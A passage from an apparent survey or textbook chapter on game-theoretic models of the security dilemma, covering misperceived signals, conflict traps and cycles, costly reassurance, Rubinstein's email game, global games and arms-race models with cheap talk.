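Up to an error rate of about 0.22, each additional false alarm causes another needless fight. At that point, conflict between normal players stops abruptly because alarms have become too unreliable to act on. From about 0.22 to 0.44, the peaceful equilibrium is the only one. Above 0.44, a conflictual equilibrium also exists, because if player 1 expects its rival to act on alarms, it now thinks a misreading is too likely for restraint to be worth the risk.

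Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit this "so-so signals are worst" effect to the political scientist James Fearon, who emphasised it in a 2020 working paper, *Coups, police shootings, and nuclear war*. As they describe it, player 2 can be most likely to play H when the error rate is intermediate. The signal is then reliable enough for player 2 to act on, but wrong often enough to cause many mistaken plays of H. In the running example, a normal player 2 plays H in 10% of encounters if signals are perfect, because it does so only against bad types. This rises to 28% at an error rate of 0.2 and falls to zero at 0.3.

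A government that improved its surveillance so that the error rate fell from 30% to 20% would therefore start fights with peaceful rivals that it had previously left alone. It would still have a reason to improve it, because player 2 gains slightly from the better signal by protecting itself against bad types. Player 1 bears nearly all the harm from the false alarms. Even at an error rate of 5%, the two players are slightly worse off in total than at 30%. With Kydd's intelligence reports, each side could lose from its own reports as well as its rival's, but here the side with the better information never loses from having it, so it cannot be relied on to hold back for its own sake.

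Poor information is still risky. At an error rate of 30%, player 2 does not respond to real attacks, so it loses 1 each time it meets a bad type. Player 2 also needs to know how poor its information is. If it misreads 30% of peaceful moves as hostile but believes it misreads only 5%, it will respond to every apparent attack and fight nearly a third of its normal rivals.

Such mistakes are quite likely, because little is known about what determines π in practice. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that misperception is more common between groups with little shared history or culture, in covert or cyber operations that are hard to observe, and where the media are unfree or badly fragmented. They add that press freedom improves information but also lets conspiracy theories spread.

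The safe range also depends on how much the two sides trust each other at the start. If prior suspicion is only 1%, an alarm from sensors with a 5% error rate raises it to about 17%, and player 2 ignores the alarm. The same sensors lead to conflict in the running example, where the players trust each other less. The range shrinks as prior suspicion grows, and with g = 0.5 and l = 1 it disappears once suspicion reaches 1/6. At a prior suspicion of 20% and an error rate of 40%, the conflictual equilibrium is the only one, although two players with the same suspicion could have kept the peace by moving simultaneously. Alarms are still just credible enough for player 2 to respond to them, and player 1, knowing this, does not risk restraint. If the error rate rises to 55%, player 2 can ignore alarms again and peace becomes possible.

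### What the simplifications leave out

Turn-taking removes the conflictual equilibrium only because, in this game, a hawkish move is never mistaken for a dovish one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) had also assumed that only dovish moves are misperceived in *Cycles of Conflict*, their model of repeated encounters between two groups. If even one hawkish move in a million were mistaken for a dovish one, a player 2 who expects everyone to play H could attribute a D signal to that error and still play H. Player 1 would then gain nothing by showing restraint, and universal conflict would again be an equilibrium.

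The escalatory equilibrium is more robust. If player 2 overlooks 20% of hawkish moves and misreads 5% of dovish ones, the highest level of mistrust at which player 1 still shows restraint falls only from 0.47 to 0.44. Turn-taking therefore still makes peace possible between parties that could not otherwise have it, but it no longer guarantees it. This matters a great deal because secret arming is common.

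With only two actions, player 2 must choose between doing nothing and retaliating fully, whereas real governments can also put forces on alert, ask for an explanation or wait. Suppose that in the running example, with an error rate of 5%, a guarded reply would give player 2 a payoff of 0.8 if player 1 had been peaceful and −0.1 if it had attacked. After an alarm, player 2's expected payoff from this reply is about 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 it expects from H, so a false alarm would lead to an alert instead of a war. This advantage disappears if waiting lowers player 2's payoff by more than the difference, and an alert might alarm player 1, who has no further move in this game. For criticism of such simplifications, Acemoglu and Wolitzky refer readers to Fearon's article *Two states, two types, two actions* (2011).

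Player 1 also cannot explain itself after a false alarm. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) builds on the *Cycles of Conflict* model by adding communication, and compares private back-channels with public diplomacy.

In the sequential game, the signal harms nobody because payoffs depend only on what the players actually did. That assumption suits a radar fault, but it fits one of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's examples less well. If a junior Athenian commander attacks a Spartan ally against orders, the ally suffers whatever Athens intended. A government that lets such an incident pass may also look weak at home. Suppose letting it pass lowers the government's payoff by 0.2, whether or not the alarm was genuine. In the running example, player 2 would then overlook an alarm only if its suspicion were 0.2 or less, which requires an error rate of at least 0.44. At such error rates, player 1 no longer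 shows restraint if it expects player 2 to retaliate after an alarm, so no error rate makes peace the only equilibrium.

The bad type is also more rigid than a real aggressor. It always plays H, as a player with prisoner's dilemma preferences would if moves were simultaneous, but an aggressor who moves first and expects an answer may do better to play D. In the running example, with a 5% error rate and the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes give their hostile type, an aggressor would expect about 0.28 from D and 0 from H. It would most like to exploit its rival, but it prefers peace to a fight. If aggressors played D for this reason, a D signal would no longer prove good motives. And if every first mover played D, all alarms would be false and player 2 would stop answering them, which would tempt the aggressor to attack again.

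## Repeated encounters and errors the other side cannot see

The one-shot sequential game ends before anyone can correct a false alarm. States and ethnic groups usually meet again, so they have a chance to correct a mistake, but it can also do more damage over repeated encounters.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the sequential game indefinitely, with player 1 moving first in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds. Types never change, and every dovish move has the same independent probability π of looking hawkish. Players learn about each other only from signals of first moves, because nobody observes the second mover's reply. Both players are completely impatient, so each maximises only its payoff in the current round.

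In the running example with π = 0.05, a normal first mover shows restraint if its suspicion is below the sequential cutoff of 0.47. Both players start with a suspicion of 0.1, so the first round opens peacefully. What happens after a false alarm depends on who can see it and how long they remember it.

### When both sides see the mistake

Suppose both players are normal and both see every signal. Player 1 plays D in round 1, but the signal reads H. Player 2's suspicion jumps to 0.69, so Player 2 answers with H and plays H again in round 2, when it moves first.

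Player 1 saw the same false alarm and knows why player 2 has turned hostile. Since a normal player 2 would now play H just as a bad one would, player 1 learns nothing from the hostile move in round 2, and its suspicion stays at 0.1. It therefore shows restraint again in round 3. There is a 95% chance that this signal reads D, which only a normal player can produce, so player 2 would then know that its rival is normal. If the signal is wrong again, player 1 tries again in round 5. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players eventually settle into permanent peace with probability 1.

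Once both players have seen a D signal from player 1, a normal player 2 would play D in the next round. If player 2's signal in that round is H, player 1's suspicion rises to 0.69 and it stops offering restraint. A bad rival can exploit player 1's tolerance only until then, while a normal rival that was misread keeps playing D until a signal correctly shows D.

Lasting conflict between normal parties in this game therefore requires more than noisy observation. The errors must also leave the two sides with different accounts of what has happened.

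### When only one side sees it

Governments can seldom tell how others have interpreted their actions. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, a country does not know whether its neighbour sees its military spending as normal or provocative, or whether the neighbour blames a border skirmish on a hot-headed lieutenant or on a change of policy.

In the private version, only the second mover sees the signal. As before, player 1 plays D in round 1, and player 2 sees H and plays H in round 2, but this time player 1 does not know about the false alarm. Of every 1,000 possible opponents, 100 are bad and would have produced the H signal that player 1 now sees. Another 45 are normal but misread player 1's opening move and retaliated. About 43 more are normal, read the opening correctly and played D, but player 1 misread that move. Player 1's suspicion that player 2 is bad is therefore 100/188, or 0.53.

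This is above the cutoff, so player 1 plays H in round 3. Any type of player 1 would have responded to player 2's hostility in the same way, so player 2 learns nothing and its suspicion stays at 0.69. From then on both players choose H in every round. A bad type would do the same, so neither player gets any evidence that could change its mind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap.

In the running example, two normal players can fall into the trap only through an error in the first round. A player that has seen even one D signal knows for certain that its rival is normal, and it keeps offering restraint whatever it sees later. The chance that two normal players end up trapped in permanent conflict is therefore 5%, and it would fall to 1% if the error rate were 1%. This version gives no reason to reject Kydd's view that tragic conflict becomes rare as information improves.

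The trap also requires errors to be rare enough that a hostile reply looks deliberate. At an error rate of 10%, player 1's suspicion after round 2 is only 0.37, so player 1 tries restraint again.

Third parties could help by telling each side how the other has interpreted its moves, which would bring the game closer to the public version. Most formal work on mediation is about reducing mistrust, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that reducing misunderstanding may be one of the most important things international organisations do. They caution that the communication needed to remove it completely may be quite hard to achieve.

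### When nobody remembers how it began

The conflict trap cannot explain why most real conflicts end. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky account for this by shortening the players' memories. Each player becomes a group made up of successive generations, each of which sees only the other group's latest move towards it. People can tell that the groups are in conflict, but not when the conflict started or whose mistake it was. They quote the historian Richard English's observation that in such conflicts "everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence".

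In most rounds normal players copy the last signal they saw, so one false alarm sets off a run of hostility. But each generation knows how many rounds have passed, and so how many chances there have been for an accident. If any earlier error would have led to the present hostility, the probability that the other group is bad, given an H signal after n rounds, is

ρₙ = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)ⁿ))

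In the running example with π = 0.05, ρₙ is 0.69 after one round, 0.53 after two and 0.44 after three. Since 0.44 is below the sequential cutoff of 0.47, the first mover in round 4 plays D even though the last signal it saw was hostile. If the other group is normal and reads the move correctly, peace returns until the next false alarm. If not, hostility continues until round 7, when the first mover tries again. The restart time, T*, is the smallest n at which ρₙ falls below the cutoff, so here T* is 3.

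At an error rate of 1%, a hostile signal damages trust much more. Suspicion is 0.92 after one round and takes 12 rounds to fall below the cutoff, which is now 0.49. In the kth round of a cycle, the chance of a hostile signal between two normal groups is 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ. The average of this chance over the cycle is the share of rounds with a hostile signal.

| Error rate (π) | Restart time (T*) | Chance of a hostile signal in a cycle's last round | Average share of rounds with a hostile signal | Average run of hostile signals |
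|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 14.3% | 9.7% | 2 rounds |
| 0.01 | 12 | 11.4% | 6.3% | 7 rounds |
| 0.001 | 118 | 11.1% | 5.7% | 61 rounds |

Errors fall fivefold between the first two rows, but the share of hostile rounds falls only from about 10% to about 6%. Further reductions in errors barely lower this share, which levels off at about 5.7%.

The reason is that a first mover who sees hostility will risk restraint only when an accident is a plausible enough explanation. When errors are very rare, the cutoff is close to 1/2, so accidental hostility has to be about as common as genuine hostility. Because 10 of every 100 groups are bad, the first mover waits until about 10 of the 90 normal ones, or 11%, would have fallen into hostility by accident. Rarer errors take longer to add up to 11%, so the groups wait longer. In each cycle, the chance that a normal pair is in conflict rises from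 almost zero to about 11%, and it averages a little over half of that.

This contradicts Kydd's prediction about the share of conflicts that are tragic. Of every 100 pairs, 81 consist of two normal groups and 19 include a bad one. At an error rate of 5%, normal pairs account for about 33% of all rounds with hostile signals. At 1%, they account for 22%. As the error rate approaches zero, their share approaches 19%, whereas in Kydd's one-shot game it approaches zero.

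Less mistrust reduces conflict. If the prior suspicion were 1% instead of 10%, the share of hostile rounds between normal groups would level off at about 0.5% rather than 5.7%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict disappears when misperception and mistrust both go to zero, which they take as a reason to address the two together. But at a suspicion of 1%, normal pairs would still account for about a fifth of hostile rounds, because conflicts with bad groups would also be rarer.

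Short memories guarantee that every conflict between normal groups ends, but they also erase proof of good faith, so the next false alarm does as much harm as the last. With full memory and an error rate of 1%, one normal pair in a hundred fights forever and the rest reach lasting peace. With one-round memory, every normal pair fights about 6% of the time. Real groups remember more than one round, but old evidence of good faith loses some of its value when leaders and aims change. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that changing types would also keep beliefs from settling.

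The exact timing of the restarts comes from the assumption that everyone knows the date. *Cycles of Conflict* also includes a version in which nobody knows it. Cycles still occur in that version, but they are irregular because players who see hostility respond with restraint only some of the time.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also interpret π as the proportion of extremists in a normal group who attack regardless of what their leaders want. The mathematics is the same, but better surveillance would not lower that proportion.

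Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical example is Colombia, where supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902. About four decades of relative peace followed. Then the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off the war known as La Violencia. Conservatives interpreted rioting in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them and escalated. Hard-liners, including the Conservative Laureano Gómez, negotiated the 1957 power-sharing agreement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky take this as a sign that the parties had not simply become more moderate.

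The stop-and-start pattern fits the model well. However, the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals' growing popularity would shut them out of power for good, which would have been a reason to fight even if they had read every Liberal move correctly. The Colombian case illustrates what a conflict cycle might look like, but it doesn't establish how much of the violence came from misreading.

### A trap that everyone can see

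In *War Signals*, Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013) derive a permanent "war trap" from a different mechanism. In their model, one ethnic group decides whether to attack another, and members of the two groups then pair up to trade. Trade is a version of the stag hunt and depends on trust. An attack makes the other group more likely to believe that the aggressors are not inclined to cooperate, so trade shrinks. With less trade to lose, there is less reason to avoid another war. Even an accidental war, such as one started by a belligerent minority, can push the groups into a state where wars recur and they trade little even in peacetime.

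Both groups can see the wars in this model, so the trap does not depend on private signals. The outcome differs from the public version of the security dilemma, where peace always returned, because people can learn different things in the two models. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, a single D signal proves that a player is normal, and one player keeps giving the other a chance to see such a signal. In the model of Rohner and colleagues, errors run in both directions, so no single event proves which type a group is. Once trust is so low that a cooperative group would go to war just as an uncooperative one would, the victims learn nothing new from war. Making errors visible therefore restores peace only if somebody still has a reason to act in a way that a bad type would not.

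Rohner and colleagues also measured how persistent civil wars are, using data on 174 countries from 1949 to 2008, divided into five-year periods. A country with a civil war in one period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next than a country without. The gap was still 30 points after they controlled for income, oil, population, ethnic divisions and other factors. A trap or a slow cycle would produce such persistence, but Rohner and colleagues mention Collier and Hoeffler's alternative explanation that wars leave behind cheap weapons, which make the next war easier to fight.

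In this theory, peace imposed from outside does not last if peacekeepers stop the fighting without reviving trade, because beliefs stay as they were.

### Paying to reassure after an alarm

Players in these models cannot talk to each other. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, a preprint from November 2025, adds messages to a game between two groups. In each round, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older player remembers only whether its own opponent in the previous round looked peaceful or hostile, and that memory is wrong with probability ε in either direction. Before both choose their actions, the older player can send a private message of reassurance at a cost.

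In the paper's equilibrium, normal senders send a costly reassuring message only after an alarming experience, and even then only some of the time. Bad types send the same message just often enough to leave the receiver undecided between trust and hostility. With g = 0.5, l = 1 and mutual peace worth 1, an alarmed sender who sees a 0.4 chance that its rival is bad follows its message with restraint only if the message costs between 0.2 and 0.6. If the message costs more, nobody sends it. If it costs less, a normal sender sends it and then attacks, because the receiver trusts the message too little for restraint to be worthwhile.

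The paper's central claim is that private reassurance makes conflict less likely to break out but does not shorten a conflict already under way. In the model, such a conflict ends only when someone mistakes a hostile move for a peaceful one. With an error rate of ε, this takes 1/ε rounds on average, or 20 rounds when ε is 5%. Here too, better observation prolongs conflict once it has started.

The claim that only alarmed parties will give something up to reassure the other side still needs a valid proof, because the current one compares the senders' gains the wrong way round. A sender with a peaceful memory thinks its rival more likely to be normal, so it stands to gain more from a persuasive message than an alarmed sender does. If the alarmed sender is indifferent between sending the message and staying silent, the sender with the peaceful memory should want to send it too.

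The paper also considers messages that sometimes leak. If the public learns that an overture succeeded, everyone may come to expect peace, and the groups then stay at peace permanently. News of a failed overture may instead lead everyone to expect conflict, which then occurs. Both outcomes are possible with the same payoffs and the same chance of a leak, so the model cannot predict which will follow. The paper recommends private channels unless a first success is likely to make the public expect peace, but the model cannot be used to judge how likely that is.

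This is compatible with the benefits of public signals in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, where publicity lets a player see that its rival has misread it. A leaked failure shows only that an attempt at peace did not work, so each side can still blame the other.

### Patience and forgiveness

A player who cares only about the current round will never accept a lower expected payoff to find out whether its rival is normal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume impatience to exclude such experiments, but the conflict trap depends on that assumption. In round 3 of the private version, with an error rate of 5%, restraint would lower player 1's expected payoff in that round by about 0.11, but would have a 23% chance of freeing two normal players from a conflict that otherwise never ends. If player 1 values each round half as much as the one before, permanent peace from the next round on is worth about 1, so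 the expected gain is roughly twice the loss.

Rarer errors make the trap much harder to escape. At an error rate of 1%, player 1 is 85% sure that its rival is bad. Restraint would lower its payoff by 0.70 and have less than an 8% chance of success, so player 1 would have to value each round at about 90% of the one before to try it. Even patient players might wait for the other side to take the risk.

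Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that unusual leaders can break a trap or a cycle, either because they look further ahead or because their gestures are harder to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey at the 1995 World Cup, when many people still associated the team with apartheid. They leave a formal model of such leadership to future work.

Patience can also prevent an arms race. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, studies two states that decide in every round whether to build nuclear weapons. Each state knows its own cost of arming, which lies between 0 and 1, but not the other's. Suppose a state gains 0.3 if it alone arms and loses 0.6 if only its rival arms. States with costs below 0.3 would then want to arm against an unarmed rival, those with costs between 0.3 and 0.6 would arm only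 for fear that the rival would, and those with costs above 0.6 would never arm.

If the states meet only once, fear of the aggressive states leads some of the others to arm too, and every state with a cost below 0.43 does so. If they meet repeatedly and value each round at 90% of the one before, only states with costs below 0.17 arm at the start. Some aggressive states also hold back, because arming would provoke any rival willing to respond.

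Pacifism has opposite effects in the two settings. If the loss from being left behind fell to 0.5, half of all states would never arm, up from 40%. In a single encounter this reassures everyone, and the share that arms falls from 43% to 38%. In the repeated game the share that arms at the start rises from 17% to 21%, because aggressive states have less retaliation to fear. Balsgaard suggests that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons because they fear starting a race. Threats of preventive war and bargains offered by the existing nuclear powers, which other models emphasise, could also explain this.

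In Balsgaard's game, each side sees without error whether the other has armed. Peace depends on the threat that if either side arms, every state willing to arm will do so forever. This threat would work badly if there were false alarms. If each side mistook the other's restraint for arming 5% of the time, two peaceful states would have only a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm.

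Research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma has looked for strategies that can withstand such errors. The best-known strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. When moves occasionally go wrong in either direction, two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating only half the time, however rare the errors are, because each mistake sets off retaliation that continues until another mistake interrupts it. With an error rate of 1%, players who instead overlook one defection in ten cooperate about 92% of the time. But a bad rival can exploit this generosity. With the payoffs of the running example, overlooking one in ten of its attacks lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per round.

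Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested this kind of generosity in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, along with a "contrite" version of tit for tat that accepts retaliation for its own mistakes without hitting back. Generosity did well against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrition did even better against those who had. But the errors in their study occurred when a player carried out its choice, so that player could know it had made a mistake. When one side privately misreads a peaceful move, the side that made the move does not know there is anything to be contrite about. It can still be generous, since overlooking an attack does not require knowing who made the mistake.

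## Doubt about what the other side believes

In the conflict trap, a private misreading did lasting harm because each side thought the other might be a bad type. But peace can also fail when two sides, A and B, are each certain that the other is peaceful. A may doubt that B knows A is peaceful, or doubt that B knows A is certain about B. These are doubts about higher-order beliefs, and they test whether peace is stable in the second sense, meaning that it survives a little added uncertainty.

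### Messages that may not arrive

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) gives the standard example. Two players face one of two games, and only player 1 learns which. Suppose the game is equally likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt of the running example. If it is the stag hunt, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

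If player 2 hears nothing, the game is almost certainly the prisoner's dilemma, so it plays H. If player 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message got lost (a 1% chance) or the confirmation did (0.99%). Player 1 therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that player 2 heard nothing and will play H. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, player 1 will risk restraint only if the chance of meeting H is at most one in three, so it plays H too. Player 2 is in the same position if it has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, and the same argument applies after any number of messages. After twenty messages, both players know that the game is the stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows, but both still play H. Rubinstein argued that even a long chain of such knowledge can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge, where the chain never ends.

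*Faulty Communication*, a later article, shows that this failure also occurs with more realistic timing and with more than two players. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each player a separate message with a 1% chance of getting lost. A player who receives one is 99% sure that the other has too. In the running example, a player needs to be only two-thirds sure, so this would work for any failure rate up to one in three. The chain of confirmations therefore does more damage in Rubinstein's game than the unreliability of messages, because each confirmation becomes a new last message that may not have arrived.

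### Uncertainty about the value of surprise

Acharya and Ramsay apply similar reasoning to states. Their two countries have no doubts about each other's motives, but they are slightly unsure of the offence–defence balance, s, which measures whether military technology favours the attacker or the defender. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if s is zero or below, because a surprise attack is then advantageous, and a stag hunt if s is above zero. Acharya and Ramsay have in mind the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure what new weapons could do, rather than the Second, when the problem was what Germany wanted.

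In the simplest version, country 1 observes s exactly and country 2 observes it with an error of at most ξ in either direction. Each country then knows that the other's reading lies within ξ of its own, and considers every value in that range equally likely. A country whose reading is above ξ is certain that the game is a stag hunt. Above 2ξ, it is certain that the other country is certain of this, and above 3ξ, it is certain that the other is certain that it is certain. A country with a reading of 100ξ has nearly a hundred layers of this certainty. Acharya and Ramsay nevertheless prove that neither country ever shows restraint, no matter how high its reading or how small the error. The result is the same in another version, where both countries make errors of up to ξ.

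The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose that countries play D at some readings, and take the lowest such reading. A country with that reading thinks there is an even chance that the other's reading is lower, in which case the other plays H. In the running example, a country should play D only if the chance of H is at most one in three, so this country would do better to play H, which contradicts the assumption.

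The same result follows from building up the beliefs one layer at a time. Acharya and Ramsay write W for the payoff from mutual restraint and w for the payoff from mutual conflict. A country that shows restraint and is attacked gets 0, and one that attacks a peaceful rival in the stag hunt gets W − b. So b is the cost of attacking a peaceful rival, and w is the cost of trusting a hostile one. A country shows restraint only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is at least

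p = w / (w + b)

The running example corresponds to w = 1, W = 2 and b = 0.5, so p is 2/3.

A country with a reading below −ξ is sure that it faces a prisoner's dilemma and plays H. To play D, its rival must therefore be at least two-thirds sure that the country's reading is above −ξ, which requires the rival's own reading to be at least −0.67ξ. But the country can work this out too, and knows that its rival will play H below −0.67ξ. It must now be two-thirds sure that the rival's reading is above −0.67ξ, so its own reading has to be at least −0.33ξ. Each further layer raises the requirement again, and after n more layers it is

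xₙ = nξ(2p − 1) − 2ξ(1 − p)

In the running example, the threshold rises by a third of ξ with each layer, so it eventually passes any reading a country could have. A reading of 100ξ is high enough for about 300 layers, but restraint requires a reading that is high enough for every layer.

The thresholds rise only if p is above 1/2, which requires b to be smaller than w. The last column of the table shows whether any equilibrium contains restraint.

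| Payoffs | g | l | p | Change in the threshold per layer | Restraint possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33ξ | No |
| w = 8, W = 12, b = 5 | −0.25 | 2 | 0.62 | +0.23ξ | No |
| Running example, with peace worth 18 instead of 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.20ξ | Yes |
| w = 4, W = 12, b = 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33ξ | Yes |

Acharya and Ramsay give the last row as an example of cooperation surviving. A country now loses twice as much by attacking a peaceful rival as by trusting a hostile one, so an even chance that the other's reading is lower no longer deters countries from cooperating. They put the minimum reading for cooperation at (1 + 2/√3)ξ, or about 2.15ξ. This looks like a sign error, because a country with a slightly lower reading would also want to cooperate. The payoffs give a threshold of (1 − 2/√3)ξ, or about −0.15ξ, so countries cooperate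 throughout the stag hunt and even at readings just below zero.

The result also requires that some possible readings make H the better choice whatever the other side does, though the countries' actual readings can be far from these. If both countries knew, and knew that the other knew, that s could never fall to zero, the argument would lack its first step and peace would be possible again.

The distribution of the errors matters more than their size. Acharya and Ramsay include a version in which readings come in whole steps. Each country reads the balance correctly with probability q and otherwise reads it one step too high. A country then puts the chance that the other's reading is one step below its own at q(1 − q/(2 − q)), which is 1/3 when q is 2/3 and about 0.16 when q is 0.9. In the running example, the two countries can therefore keep the peace at readings of 2 or more if their instruments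 are right more than two-thirds of the time. When readings can take any value, greater accuracy does not help in this way, because the other's reading is always as likely to be below a country's own as above it.

### Risk dominance

The idea that a small error can decide between peace and conflict comes from economics. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied what they called global games, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. They showed that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error vanishes. In a symmetric game like the security dilemma, this is the equilibrium where both players take the action that is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

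Against such a rival, D pays (1 − l)/2 and H pays g/2, so peace is risk dominant when

g + l < 1

In the running example the sum is 1.5. Mutual peace, worth 10 on the original scale, would have to be worth more than 14 to become risk dominant. The condition is equivalent to a mistrust cutoff above one half in the simultaneous game. The running example's cutoff is 1/3, so these models rule out peace even with no mistrust, whereas in the simultaneous game peace looked safe with mistrust of 0.1.

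*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out in detail an example from van Damme and Carlsson's work that shows where the even odds come from. Two players decide whether to invest. Staying out yields 0, while investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. If θ is above 1, it is best to invest whatever the other does, and if θ is below 0, it is best to stay out. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out.

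Now suppose that each player sees θ with a small error. A player whose signal is just above 0 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other's signal is below 0, so it stays out. A player with a slightly higher signal expects this and stays out too, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher signals, up to 1/2. Similar reasoning, starting from 1 and working down, leads every player with a signal above 1/2 to invest. A player whose signal is exactly 1/2 thinks the other is as likely to invest as not and is indifferent. The threshold stays at 1/2 however small the error is.

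In Acharya and Ramsay's game, no reading makes restraint the best choice regardless of what the other does, so confidence never starts to spread. Universal conflict is always an equilibrium, and a peaceful equilibrium also exists when g + l is below 1. They also argue that risk dominance matters in the earlier work only because the errors there are symmetric. Their more general condition depends on how likely a country thinks it is that the other has a worse reading than its own. Pauzner and others extended van Damme and Carlsson's result to games with many players and actions, and found that the outcome is still unique when errors are tiny but may depend on fine details of the errors. Nobody is likely to know those details for two real governments.

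Information that both sides can see has a different effect. Morris and Shin point out that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce what everyone already knew. The reaction makes sense if traders care about each other's responses, because they also learn from a public statement what other traders have heard. A sufficiently precise public signal can restore multiple equilibria in a global game. If two governments trusted the same published assessment of the military balance, peace could be possible again, although they might still end up in conflict.

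### Fear that spreads from a few committed armers

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reach a similar result without shared uncertainty about technology. They start from a story by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

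In their model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. A country that builds alone gains v, and one that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d. If neither builds, both get 0. Countries whose costs are below v always build, like the bad types elsewhere. Any other country would stay unarmed if it were sure that its rival would too.

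Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with v = 0.05 and d = 2. The 5% of countries that are committed armers create a 5% chance of losing 2, which is enough to make countries with costs up to about 0.15 build as well. The chance of meeting an armed rival is then 15%, so countries with costs up to 0.34 also build. The next step raises that limit to 0.71, and the one after that brings in all the rest. If only one country in a thousand were a committed armer, every country would still end up building, but after nine steps instead of four. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the only equilibrium is for every country to build.

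The fear spreads to everyone when, for every cost c, d times the share of countries with costs below c is at least c. Each country that builds out of fear then gives the next one enough reason to build. If low costs are rare, the process soon stops. For example, if the share of countries with costs below c is c² instead of c, committed armers are 0.25% of all countries, and fear raises the share that builds only to about 0.3%. Fear also did not spread to every state in Balsgaard's single-encounter arms race, because the loss from being left behind was smaller than the cost of the most expensive weapons programmes.

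Fear does not spread this way among Kydd's security seekers, because his model has only a few distinct types. If greedy states are rare enough, no security seeker has a reason to arm, and the process never starts. With Baliga and Sjöström's continuous range of costs, some state is always so close to indifferent about arming that a slight fear leads it to arm. It is hard to say which model is closer to real governments. The spread of fear does not depend on risk dominance, but it does require the cost of arming to vary considerably among governments.

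It also requires doubt on both sides. In the running example with v = 0.05, if everyone knew that one country's cost was above 0.15, that country could stay unarmed despite the 5% chance of a committed rival. The other country would then arm only if it were committed. In the basic simultaneous game, doubt on one side was enough to cause conflict if it exceeded the cutoff.

Fear can spread only if one side's arming makes the other more inclined to arm. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a later bargaining model to show that arming has this effect when the losses from conflict are small and moving first gives a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects its rival to be aggressive becomes more likely to back down. Models of spreading fear may therefore poorly describe rivals for whom war would be ruinous.

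### Why talk helps in one model and fails in the other

An arms control treaty that no court can enforce is cheap talk. At first sight it should achieve nothing, since every country would send whatever message kept its rival from arming. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that an arms race always follows when tough countries admit to being tough and the rest claim to be peaceful.

They find a less obvious arrangement that works, in which countries fall into three groups by their cost of arming. The toughest countries, which have the lowest costs, say "Dove" and then build weapons anyway. Normal countries, which have the highest costs, also say "Dove" but stay unarmed if they hear "Dove" in return. The fairly tough countries in between say "Hawk". Neither country builds if both say "Hawk", but both build if only one says it.

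When costs are again spread evenly, d = 2 and the committed share is 1% (v = 0.01), about 7% of countries are in the toughest group, 11% in the fairly tough group and 81% in the normal group. The table shows the expected payoff for a country in each group under each plan.

| Cost of building | Say "Hawk" | Say "Dove", then build | Say "Dove" and mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (toughest) | −0.027 | −0.022 | −0.147 |
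| 0.12 (fairly tough) | −0.106 | −0.112 | −0.157 |
| 0.5 (normal) | −0.443 | −0.492 | −0.200 |

The toughest country can arm cheaply and mostly wants an unarmed rival, so it pretends to be a dove. A normal country finds arming so expensive that it accepts some risk of betrayal. A fairly tough country values certainty more, so it says "Hawk." It then faces an armed rival more often, but it always knows what the rival will do and never pays to arm against one that stays unarmed. Because fairly tough countries identify themselves, a normal country that hears "Dove" is less likely to face a rival that can arm cheaply, which stops fear from spreading.

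Without talk, both countries in this example always build. With talk, when 1% of countries are committed armers, neither side builds in 68% of encounters, one side arms alone in about 12%, and both arm in the remaining 21%. If only one country in a thousand is a committed armer, neither side builds in 88% of encounters. No form of talk can remove all the betrayals without making conflict certain again, because committed armers will never reveal themselves. With these costs, the arrangement breaks down when their share passes about 3.7%, so it could not have helped in the earlier example with 5%. Even below that share, there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and builds.

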